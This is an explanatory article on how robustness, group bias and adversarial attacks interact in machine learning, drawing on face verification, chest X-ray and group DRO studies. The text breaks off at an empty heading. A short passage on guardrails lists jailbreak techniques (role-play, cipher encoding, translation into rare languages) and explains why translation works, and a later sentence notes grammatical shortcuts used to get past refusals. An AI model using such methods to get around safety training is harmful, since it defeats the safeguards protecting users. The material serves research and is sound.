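# How robustness, bias and adversarial resilience interact in AI safety

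## What bias, robustness and adversarial resilience mean

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. Adversarial resilience is robustness to deliberate attacks, and most technical papers call it adversarial robustness. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, not the bias of a statistical estimator.

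Each property has a large literature of its own. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, Cresswell (2025) argues that studying them separately misses how work on one property can undo work on another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly warns in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that addressing such properties one at a time will not make a system trustworthy. How the properties interact depends a good deal on how one defines each.

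### How a model learns and where it decides

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its developers collect examples labeled with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss, which measures how far its answers are from the right ones, averaged over the training examples. The developers then test the classifier on examples they held back. A good result shows that it can handle new examples of the same kind, but is much weaker evidence that it can handle examples of another kind. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use a distribution shift.

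Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible inputs, where the answer changes. For a two-class model whose answer is the sign of a score f(x), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines the boundary as the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. The closer an input is to the boundary, the smaller the change that can flip the answer.

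*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical stages of training a language model. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge quantity of internet writing, then trains on a smaller set of good answers, and finally is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the kind of answer that human raters preferred. Developers test the result with sets of questions and with people or programs that try to make it misbehave. Because the output is open-ended text, it has no single yes-or-no boundary, although the choice between answering a request and refusing it behaves much like one.

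### One face-verification system, three failures

A face verification system that controls an office door compares a live photograph with the one on file, computes a similarity score, and opens the door if the score reaches a set threshold. It can make two kinds of error, and *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives the usual definitions of their rates. The false match rate is the share of photo pairs showing different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

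If the system works well at noon but turns employees away at dusk, it has failed in robustness, even though no one has attacked it. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, point out that "robust" alone is too vague to test. A testable claim has to specify what should stay stable, which change it should withstand, over what range, and how much loss is tolerable. For the door, the claim might be that the false non-match rate rises by no more than one percentage point as the light falls from full daylight to a given level of dusk. One of their examples is a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. During training, it performed as well as certified ophthalmologists, but in a field study in Thailand, published in 2020, it could not grade many of the images because of the lighting in which staff had taken them.

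The system is biased if it errs more often for one group of employees than for another. NIST tests commercial and academic face recognisers for this kind of bias, and *FRTE Demographics*, its results page, separates two mechanisms. False non-matches depend strongly on picture quality. A camera that under-exposes dark-skinned people or over-exposes fair-skinned people will raise the rate for that group, as will a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are good, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another.

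Besides computational and statistical bias, NIST recognizes both systemic bias, found in institutions and society, and human-cognitive bias, found in the people who build a system or interpret its output. A measured gap in error rates may come from any of these.

The third failure requires an attacker. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack in which researchers printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that made a face recogniser miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. An attacker who knows the model's internals can compute the change directly. One who can only submit images and see the model's answers needs repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

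Many attackers use no mathematics. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020, including some that used masks, deepfakes or photographs of other people. US prosecutors described a later fraud in which a man used wigs.

Dusk and the printed glasses both count as robustness problems, and *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, treats natural changes and attacks as the two main branches of the subject. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that a test of one should not stand in for a test of the other. An attacker searches for the single worst change within a small range, whereas natural changes are often much larger and are not chosen for their effect. A model may fail on a crafted pattern that would almost never occur by chance, or resist every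 tiny crafted change and still fail in fog.

Adversarial resilience, as defined above, means withstanding an attack, whereas in NIST's framework "resilience" means the ability to return to normal function after something has gone wrong.

### The measures

Write X for an input, Y for the right answer, f(X) for the model's answer and A for the group a person belongs to. Pr stands for probability. Group fairness is the general name for a requirement that some measured quantity be about equal across groups, and the simplest version is accuracy parity. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, write it as follows, for every group a:

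Accuracy parity: | Pr(f(X) ≠ Y given A = a) − Pr(f(X) ≠ Y) | ≤ α

In words, no group's error rate may differ from the overall error rate by more than an agreed amount α.

Accuracy parity can hide large differences in the kinds of errors each group faces. Suppose the door system is tested on two groups of employees, with 1,000 same-person pairs and 1,000 different-person pairs for each. In the first group it wrongly rejects 90 pairs and wrongly accepts 10. In the second it wrongly rejects 10 and wrongly accepts 90. Both groups have an error rate of 5%, so accuracy parity holds. Yet the system is nine times as likely to lock out people in the first group, and nine times as likely to accept an impostor as someone in the second.

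Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, catches the difference. For two groups, 0 and 1, it requires:

Equalized odds: Pr(f(X) = 1 given A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(f(X) = 1 given A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

At the door, f(X) = 1 means "same person". The case y = 1 requires the system to accept genuine employees at the same rate in both groups, and the case y = 0 requires equal false match rates. The invented system above fails both requirements, because it accepts 91% of genuine employees in one group and 99% in the other, and its false match rates are 1% and 9%. Tests of real face recognisers also compare error rates between groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, which recommends one threshold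 for everybody and separate false match and false non-match rates for each group.

For attacks the usual measure is robust error, the share of inputs that the model already gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong with a change τ no larger than ε:

Robust error = Pr(some τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε gives f(X + τ) ≠ Y)

Here ‖τ‖ is the size of the change, for example the largest alteration to any single pixel. Zhang and colleagues split this quantity into two parts:

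Robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the model's error rate on unaltered inputs, Pr(f(X) ≠ Y). Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so a small change can make the model misclassify them. If the door system misjudges 20 pairs in 1,000, and an attacker could flip another 150 that it judges correctly, natural error is 2%, boundary error is 15% and robust error is 17%. Two groups can have the same natural error but very different boundary errors, which is a form of robustness bias.

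Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a natural error of 0, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a strip with the opposite label. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because moving a point never changes its answer.

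That second classifier is useless, but it would also satisfy equalized odds because, as Hardt and colleagues note, any constant answer does. A face-recognition lock that rejects everyone is fair by this measure and immune to forged faces. Fairness and robustness scores therefore mean little unless reported alongside accuracy.

Robust error also covers only changes up to size ε. A wig or the dim light at dusk changes an image by more than that, so robust error does not measure how a model handles either.

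Cresswell defines the attacked version of an input as the point within ε of the original where the loss is greatest. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the model on these worst cases with their correct labels so that it learns to resist them.

### Poisoning, jailbreaks and guardrails

An attacker may also act earlier through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to damage the resulting model. Someone who added doctored photographs to the door system's training set could teach it to admit anyone wearing a particular hat.

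A language model's guardrail is refusal training or a filter meant to stop the model from giving harmful output. It can fail through over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, or harmful compliance, which is answering a harmful request with harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model produce what its training taught it to refuse. The techniques that Vassilev and colleagues list include role-play, encoding the request in a cipher, and translating it into a less common language. Translation can work because it puts the request outside the data that the developers used for safety training, which makes it a deliberate distribution shift.

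### Four ways two failures can be linked

A tester might find that the door system makes more errors for one group of employees and also works badly in poor light. The claim that these two problems "interact" could mean at least four things.

The two failures may share a cause, but finding them in the same group does not show that they do. Both could arise if the training set held few photographs of this group, and fewer still in dim light. NIST names under-representation in training data as one possible reason why false match rates differ between groups. But the high false match rate might come from the training data and the high false non-match rate from a badly placed lamp. Establishing a shared cause requires changing the suspected one, here by adding the missing photographs and retraining, and finding that both error rates fall.

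A different claim is that one failure makes the other worse, so the gap between the groups grows as the light dims. To test this, researchers can degrade the same people's pictures and measure the gap again, without retraining the model.

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) comes close to this experiment. Geradts generated 4,991 synthetic people in 18 ancestry groups and rendered them as passport photos, simulated video and degraded surveillance stills. Geradts then ran eight face recognisers on the images, resetting the match threshold for each image type so that the average false match rate was one in a thousand. The groups hardly differed on passport photos. On the stills and video, the recognisers mistook strangers for the same person two to three times as often as average when the faces were Afro-Caribbean, Indonesian, or South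 or Southeast Asian, and almost never when they were European.

The evidence from real photographs in the same study is less clear. For seven open-source systems, the ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups on one collection of real faces was 2.8 to 3.6 with the original pictures and 3.2 to 3.9 with degraded ones. On another collection, it was 6 to 19 with the originals and 9 to 20 with degraded pictures. So the gap does seem to widen in bad images, but by much less than the synthetic faces suggest, and most of it was already there in the originals. On the synthetic faces, most of the ancestry effect also remained after a statistical correction for image quality and for personal attributes such as age and glasses.

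Third, repairing one failure may make the other worse. The office might respond to complaints from the group that keeps getting locked out by lowering the threshold for its members. (Hardt and colleagues' method for reaching equalized odds also uses thresholds that depend on the group.) More genuine employees would get in, but a forged picture of one of them would also need a lower score to open the door. This can happen even if the original failures were unrelated, because both depend on the threshold. Tran and colleagues describe a less obvious route, in which a training penalty for unequal losses moves the decision boundary closer to the data on average. Showing that a repair has such an effect requires comparing the same system with and without it, and measuring both failures each time. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this comparison for any new defence, though they admit that it adds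 to the cost of testing.

Finally, one failure may hide the other from the tester without changing how the system behaves. A recogniser has to find faces before it can compare them. With its default setting, the commercial system in Geradts's study found no face in 22% of the images, mostly stills and video frames with small faces. A less strict setting reduced this to 3.3%. A tester who kept the default would have unknowingly excluded most of the difficult images from the evaluation, and with them the conditions in which the synthetic groups differed most.

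An average can also hide differences between groups. Forensic laboratories convert similarity scores into a statement of how strongly the evidence supports a match. Geradts found that using one conversion rule for everybody overstated that strength for some groups and understated it for European faces, with about a fivefold difference between the extremes. The usual overall measure of quality does not reveal such a shift. Testing the same system again, with the lost images restored and the results broken down by group, settles whether it is biased.

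## How one weakness in what a model learns can produce all three failures

The best-studied cause that the three failures can share is the shortcut feature, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects examples. One image classifier recognized cows on grass but failed when they stood elsewhere, because it had learned to detect the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

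### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training lowers a model's average loss, and the model can learn any feature that helps do this. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A person would sort the pictures by shape, but the network sorted them by location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. Nothing in the training data favored shape over location, since either was enough to classify every picture correctly.

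When several features predict the correct label, a network tends to learn the easiest one. The most common loss function for classifiers provides little further training signal once the network has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimization methods also favor simple functions. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because cows mostly stand on grass in larger datasets too. The usual test on held-out examples doesn't reveal the problem either, because those examples contain the same shortcut.

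### A worked example

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the tube instead.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 X-rays, 900 from patients in group A and 100 from patients in group B. Group B's patients usually have their X-ray before treatment, so their collapsed lungs seldom come with a drain. Training could arrive at either of two rules, with these invented error rates:

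| Rule | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the drain | 18 of 900 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 5.8% | 40% |
| Look at the lung | 72 of 900 (8%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 8% | 8% |

Training that minimizes average error will choose the drain rule, which is biased against group B. The rule also lacks robustness. At a second hospital, where group B makes up 60% of patients, its error rate rises to 24.8%, while the lung rule stays at 8%. And it offers an attacker an opening. Someone who wants a false diagnosis for an insurance claim can paint a tube onto a healthy X-ray without touching the lung. Switching to the lung rule would remove all three problems, which is the evidence one would want for a shared cause. (Real networks usually mix several features instead of choosing one.)

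Real models do take this shortcut. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard image network on 2,307 X-rays, in which three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with a quarter of the others. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC was 0.995 on sick patients with a drain and healthy patients without one. It fell to 0.226 on sick patients without a drain and healthy patients with one, which means the model usually gave the healthy patient the higher score.

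Kina and Petersen then left the network unchanged and corrected only its scores, as though the disease were equally common with and without a drain. If 75% of patients with a drain are sick and 25% of those without, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain and a score of 0.25 for a patient without one both become 0.5. After the correction, AUROC was 0.73 in both kinds of case. The network had therefore learned something about lungs too, but its last step, which turns features into a score, gave the drain too much weight. The test sets were small, at 100 images, and the correction requires a record of whether each new patient has a drain.

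Newer kinds of model have the same weakness. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match images with text. All six did worse on X-rays without drains.

In language models, the shortcut can be grammatical. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, describe a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?". They also trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 on sentences in which each topic had its own grammatical pattern. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly when the pattern matched the topic and 40% when the pattern came from another topic. Swapping key words for their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the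 same. They found signs of the same dependence in models they had not trained this way, and used it to get past refusals.

### Training for the worst group

One remedy is to change what training minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, divides the training examples into groups and minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest. Write L_g(f) for the average loss of model f in group g:

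Group DRO: choose f to minimize the largest L_g(f) over all groups g

If the groups are groups of people, this is a fairness rule. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, show that it is also a robustness rule. Suppose the mix of groups changes after training, so that group g now makes up a share q_g of the cases. The expected loss is then the sum of q_g L_g(f) over all groups, which is a weighted average. A weighted average can never exceed its largest member, and it equals that member when all the weight falls on it. Hence:

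Largest value of Σ q_g L_g(f) over all mixes q = largest L_g(f) over all groups g

With the drain rule, the error rate is 2% + 38% × q, where q is group B's share of the patients. The rate is 5.8% at the training share of 10%, exceeds the lung rule's 8% once q passes about 16%, and reaches 40% when every patient belongs to group B. Guaranteeing a maximum error rate for the worst-served group is therefore equivalent to guaranteeing it for any mix of the groups.

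Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% in the worst group. The gap was larger on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, when the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

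At first, group DRO helped only a little with the birds and not at all with the faces. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training image, including the rare ones, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. The errors appeared only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the networks could fit the training data, either by penalizing large parameters or by stopping training early. With a strong penalty, standard training sacrificed accuracy on the rare groups, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, while group DRO's reached 84.6%.

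They also compared tuned versions of three methods, including a simpler one that trains the network on examples from every group equally often. The task in their third dataset, MultiNLI, is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions in it often contain words such as "never", which a network can use as a shortcut.

| Dataset | Standard training: average / worst group | Equal sampling: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
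|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image tasks, equal sampling gave most of the same benefit. Conditions in the Waterbirds experiment were also more favorable than they would be in practice, because Sagawa and colleagues tuned the methods on a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

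Later studies reproduce the gap, though not its exact size. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% average and 70.7% worst-group accuracy for standard training on Waterbirds, and 95.3% and 44.9% on CelebA. It also reports that a standard model was right 81% of the time when all the CelebA groups were equally common. As the test allowed the mix to move further from equal shares, accuracy under the worst permitted mix fell to 74%, 66%, 58%, and finally the 45% of the worst group alone.

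Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), it raised accuracy in the Waterbirds minority groups from 60% to 83% when every image had a group label, but brought no improvement when only some images had one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes inside a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group, and most existing methods lost considerable worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, which accounts for such changes during training, held up better.

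### Fairness at a second hospital

Moving a model to another hospital changes both the mix of patients and the images within each group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied how this affects fairness. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnostic task, the training method, its settings and the demographic attribute. They tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often the model missed disease, which is one of the two error rates that equalized odds requires to be equal across groups.

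Standard models had fairness gaps of up to 30% between age groups. To test whether the models used demographic shortcuts, Yang and colleagues froze each network's internal features and trained a second classifier to predict the patient's demographic group from them. The more accurate this classifier was, the larger the fairness gap tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that detect the absence of disease, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect collapsed lungs. This fits the shortcut explanation but does not prove it, because a network can encode demographic information without using it to diagnose.

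Methods for removing the shortcut, such as group DRO, closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall performance, but the fairness gains did not reliably carry over to other places. In all 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that performed better in Boston also performed better elsewhere. In five of those combinations, though, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere was positive but weak.

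Yang and colleagues explain such reversals by splitting the new gap into parts:

Gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, had no significant gap there between women and men in how often it declared sick people healthy. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a significant gap. The second term in the formula is this difference in robustness between groups. A model can therefore be fair where its developers test it and unfair elsewhere because its results worsen more for one group.

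Developers often have no data from the hospitals that will later use their model, so Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model from the Boston data alone. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose features revealed least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

This may not hold in general. Sex is a cause of some diseases, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a model that cannot use it may diagnose them less well. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), a paper on models that write X-ray reports, an earlier fairness method based on adversarial learning scored only 9.36 on a measure of clinical quality, compared with 34.32 for the paper's own method.

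The problem persists in more recent studies. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) found that an existing method, FairCLIP, improved fairness between races over an ordinary image-and-text model by 33.84% with no further training, but by 14.14% after transfer learning. AdFair-CLIP's own method kept an improvement of 31.89%. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a leading chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists on five datasets and found that the model had consistently larger gaps between groups.

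### What attackers exploit

An attacker can use cues much smaller than a chest drain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right answer well but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. In one experiment, they altered each training image until a standard model represented it much like some other image, then gave it the other image's label. The new labels look wrong to a person. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and confirmed that a new model trained on these images does well on ordinary ones. The alterations must therefore have carried information that also predicts the class in ordinary images.

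Not every brittle feature is a shortcut, however. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some are artifacts of the dataset, while others are tied to meaningful features of the object. An artifact of one hospital's scanner will probably fail both at another hospital and under attack. A faint texture at the edge of a collapsed lung might work in every hospital and still be easy for an attacker to erase. Conversely, a drain is an unreliable sign of disease but too large for an attacker to add with imperceptible changes to the pixels.

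Some attacks do not exploit a predictive feature. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network, then tested the altered images on four copies that differed only in their random starting values. An attack should fool the copies only if it exploits a real pattern in the data rather than a quirk of the first network. They call these quirks "adversarial bugs". Many of the weakest successful attacks relied on bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used brittle features. The bugs were also easy to disturb. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recolored images from attacks designed not to fool the copies, the network returned to the correct answer 86% of the time, compared with less than 5% for ordinary attacks.

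Geirhos and colleagues claimed only that shortcut learning explains adversarial examples "at least partly", and their caution now looks right. Removing shortcuts should make some attacks harder, but would leave the bugs and the brittle features that are not artifacts. The data are also hard to clean. Crawford and colleagues found brittle features even in images that researchers had rebuilt to contain only robust ones.

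### The same mathematics, with different distances

Group DRO and adversarial training both choose the model that does best against an opponent who picks the worst case:

Group DRO: minimize over f the largest value, over all mixes q, of Σ q_g L_g(f)

Adversarial training: minimize over f the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest loss(f(x + τ), y) with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε

The opponent in group DRO changes only how common each group is, while the one in adversarial training alters every example and keeps the group proportions fixed. A guarantee against one doesn't imply a guarantee against the other. For example, a model could perform equally well for all groups on clean images and fail for all of them under attack.

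There is a closer match between local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the answer the same, and individual fairness, which means that similar people get similar outcomes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed this kind of fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). It is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast a function's output may change as its input changes:

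Individual fairness: D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′) for all pairs of people x and x′

Local robustness at x: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here d measures how different two people are, D measures how different their outcomes are, and K is a constant. If d also measures the size of a change to an input, the fairness condition provides some robustness. Suppose a lender's model gives scores from 0 to 1, approves loans from 0.5 upward, and satisfies the condition with K = 2. A change of size 0.05 to an application can move its score by at most 0.10. A change that small can't get an applicant with a score of 0.35 approved, but it might be enough for one with 0.45.

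But the two distances serve different purposes. In local robustness, the distance describes what an attacker could change, such as every pixel by a small amount. Researchers may choose it badly, for example by ignoring wigs and masks, but a successful attack outside the assumed range can reveal the mistake.

Choosing the distance in individual fairness means deciding which people deserve similar treatment, which is a moral choice. For example, two loan applicants might have the same income, but one spent two years out of work to care for a child. Data may show how often people with such a gap repay their loans, but not whether the gap should count as a difference between the applicants. A lender who decides that it should can satisfy the fairness condition exactly and still treat the two very differently.

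For the same reason, bias does not always come from a feature that fails elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions. The tool preferred men, and removing names did not help because it could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. If recruiters at other companies had the same preference, these details would predict their decisions too. The model would then be biased but robust to the change of company. Testing it against recruiters' decisions would not reveal a fault, because those decisions are the labels and they contain the bias.

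### Conflicting invariances and the causal graph

In such a case, fairness conflicts with robustness, because a stable and predictive cue is also one that many people would forbid. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that conflicts of this kind have a common structure. Each property requires a model's behavior to stay the same under a different kind of change. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute such as age or sex changes. Robustness, by which they mean robustness to distribution shift and not to attack, requires it when the hospital or the population changes. They treat privacy and explainability in the same way. Maximizing accuracy on the training data, however, favors using every correlation, including those that fairness or robustness rules out. They propose working out how each correlation arises and making the model ignore only the objectionable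 ones.

This requires a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) gives an example graph of university admissions in which race affects admission by several paths, including one through choice of department and another through hobbies. With such a graph, a developer can try to keep race's influence along one path and block it along another.

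Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the idea with 6,000 simulated patients. The task is to predict who will return to hospital within 30 days, and they sort the paths as follows:

| Path | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Age → laboratory results → readmission | Keep, as legitimate medical information |
| Age → insurance type → readmission | Block, as unfair |
| Age → readmission directly | Block, as unfair |
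| Hospital → readmission | Keep, as a real difference in policy |
| Hospital → measurement artifact | Ignore, since the artifact does not affect readmission |

A standard fairness penalty pushes the average prediction to be equal across age groups, but it does not distinguish between the legitimate path and the unfair one. It weakened both, reduced accuracy and made the model depend more on the measurement artifact, a shortcut. The causal model, which used only laboratory results and the identity of the hospital, scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method that did not use the full graph scored higher on robustness, measured at a hospital left out of training. It combined group DRO over several simulated hospitals with copies of the patients' records in which the insurance type had been changed.

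The simulation shows that the idea can work, but its design favors the causal model, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. That model was given the true graph. It was also the only model given the hospital's identity directly, which may account for some of its accuracy. Its explainability score is perfect by definition, because the score measures reliance on the features chosen using the graph. All the results come from one graph with one set of numbers.

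In practice, someone has to supply the graph. Binkyte and colleagues discuss getting it from experts or from algorithms that infer it from data. Experts' judgments are subjective and hard to extend to large systems, while the algorithms are sensitive to noise and depend on assumptions that may not hold. Observational data alone generally cannot show which correlations reflect stable causes. Training on data from many different hospitals partly substitutes for a graph, but the model will still learn any misleading correlation that all the hospitals share.

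Even a correct graph doesn't settle which effects are fair to use. In the simulation, insurance type does affect readmission, and its coefficient is as large as that of the laboratory results. The graph has an arrow for each, and people decided that the laboratory results were a legitimate influence and insurance type an unfair one. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some disagreements about fairness are moral ones like this, and say that a graph at least makes them visible. This is an advantage over a penalty that suppresses everything correlated with age.

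A wrong causal graph could do harm without warning. Suppose laboratory machines in some hospitals give higher readings, but the graph has no arrow from hospital to laboratory results. The causal model would treat the results as a stable medical cause and make errors wherever the machines differed. If older patients mostly went to hospitals with those machines, the errors would mostly affect them.

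Binkyte and colleagues recommend features that cause the outcome, because these stay predictive when conditions change, but this advice is hard to apply to diagnosis from images. A collapsed lung causes both its own appearance on the X-ray and, through a doctor's decision, the presence of a drain, so neither feature is a cause of the disease. To choose the lung's outline over the drain, a developer has to know that anatomy varies less between hospitals than treatment does, and a causal graph that shows only arrows doesn't include that information.

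How much damage a wrong graph does in practice is still unclear. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that such a graph can impose the wrong invariances, but they did not vary the graph in their simulation. Their code is public, so a simple first test would be to delete or reverse one arrow at a time, rebuild the causal model from the altered graph, and measure its accuracy and fairness at the hospital left out of training.

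## Attacks that harm some groups more than others

Breaking down error rates by group reveals a bias like the chest-drain model's, but another kind of disadvantage doesn't appear in error rates. A model may classify two groups equally well while one group's inputs lie closer to the decision boundary, which makes them easier to attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) called this robustness bias.

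### Equal accuracy, unequal exposure

In one hard case, a classifier sorts points on a plane into two classes and gets every one right. Each point also belongs to one of two subgroups, circles or crosses. An attacker may move any point by up to a fixed distance τ, which is enough to push 70% of the circles across the decision boundary but only 30% of the crosses.

Ordinary fairness measures, such as accuracy parity and equalized odds, show no gap between subgroups here, because they compare a model's answers on unaltered inputs and this classifier gets all of those right. Nanda and colleagues draw a second boundary through the same points. It is also 100% accurate, but it exposes only 30% of each subgroup. A developer who looked only at accuracy and these fairness measures would have no reason to prefer the second boundary.

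The difference matters because attackers choose their targets. If the two subgroups are equally large, the first classifier has a robust error of 50%, but an attacker who targets only circles succeeds 70% of the time. Similarly, a thief who could pose as any employee to enter an office would pick someone from the group that is easiest to imitate. Under Nanda and colleagues' definition, a system is free of robustness bias only if an attacker has no reason to prefer one group to another.

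### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Their measure is the share of a group that a given attack budget cannot reach:

Safe share of group P at τ = (members of P that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than τ from the boundary) ÷ (all members of P)

In the hard case, this is 30% for the circles and 70% for the crosses. If τ equals the ε used to define robust error, a group's safe share is one minus its robust error.

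A group may be worse off under small attacks and better off under large ones, so a single value of τ can mislead. Nanda and colleagues therefore plot the safe share as τ grows and compare the areas under the curves:

σ(P) = (area for P − area for everyone else) ÷ (area for everyone else)

A negative σ means that P is less robust than the rest. This score mixes robustness with accuracy, because the area under a group's curve equals the average distance of its members from the boundary, with misclassified members counted as zero. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of one group and 60% of another, and the correctly classified members of each group lie at an average distance of 0.5 from the boundary. The areas are then 0.40 and 0.30, so the second group gets a σ of −25%, even though its correctly classified members are just as far from the boundary.

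A formula gives the exact distance to a linear model's boundary. A deep network's boundary is too convoluted for such a formula, so Nanda and colleagues estimate the distance with two kinds of bound.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from a photograph x to the model's nearest boundary. If changing x into x̃ changes the model's answer, a boundary lies between them, so the nearest one is at most ‖x − x̃‖ from x. A group could appear robust merely because the attack missed smaller successful changes to its photographs. Nanda and colleagues used two attacks that look for the smallest successful change, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner.

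Randomized smoothing provides a lower bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary. It turns the network into a new classifier, which averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a slight shift of the input can't change the result, because the noisy copies would be mostly the same as before. The margin determines a radius within which the answer stays the same, with high probability, and this radius is the lower bound.

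However, the lower bound applies to the smoothed classifier and the upper bound to the original network, so the true distance for either model may not lie between them. Nanda and colleagues advise against putting much weight on comparisons between the two bounds.

### Results on photographs of faces

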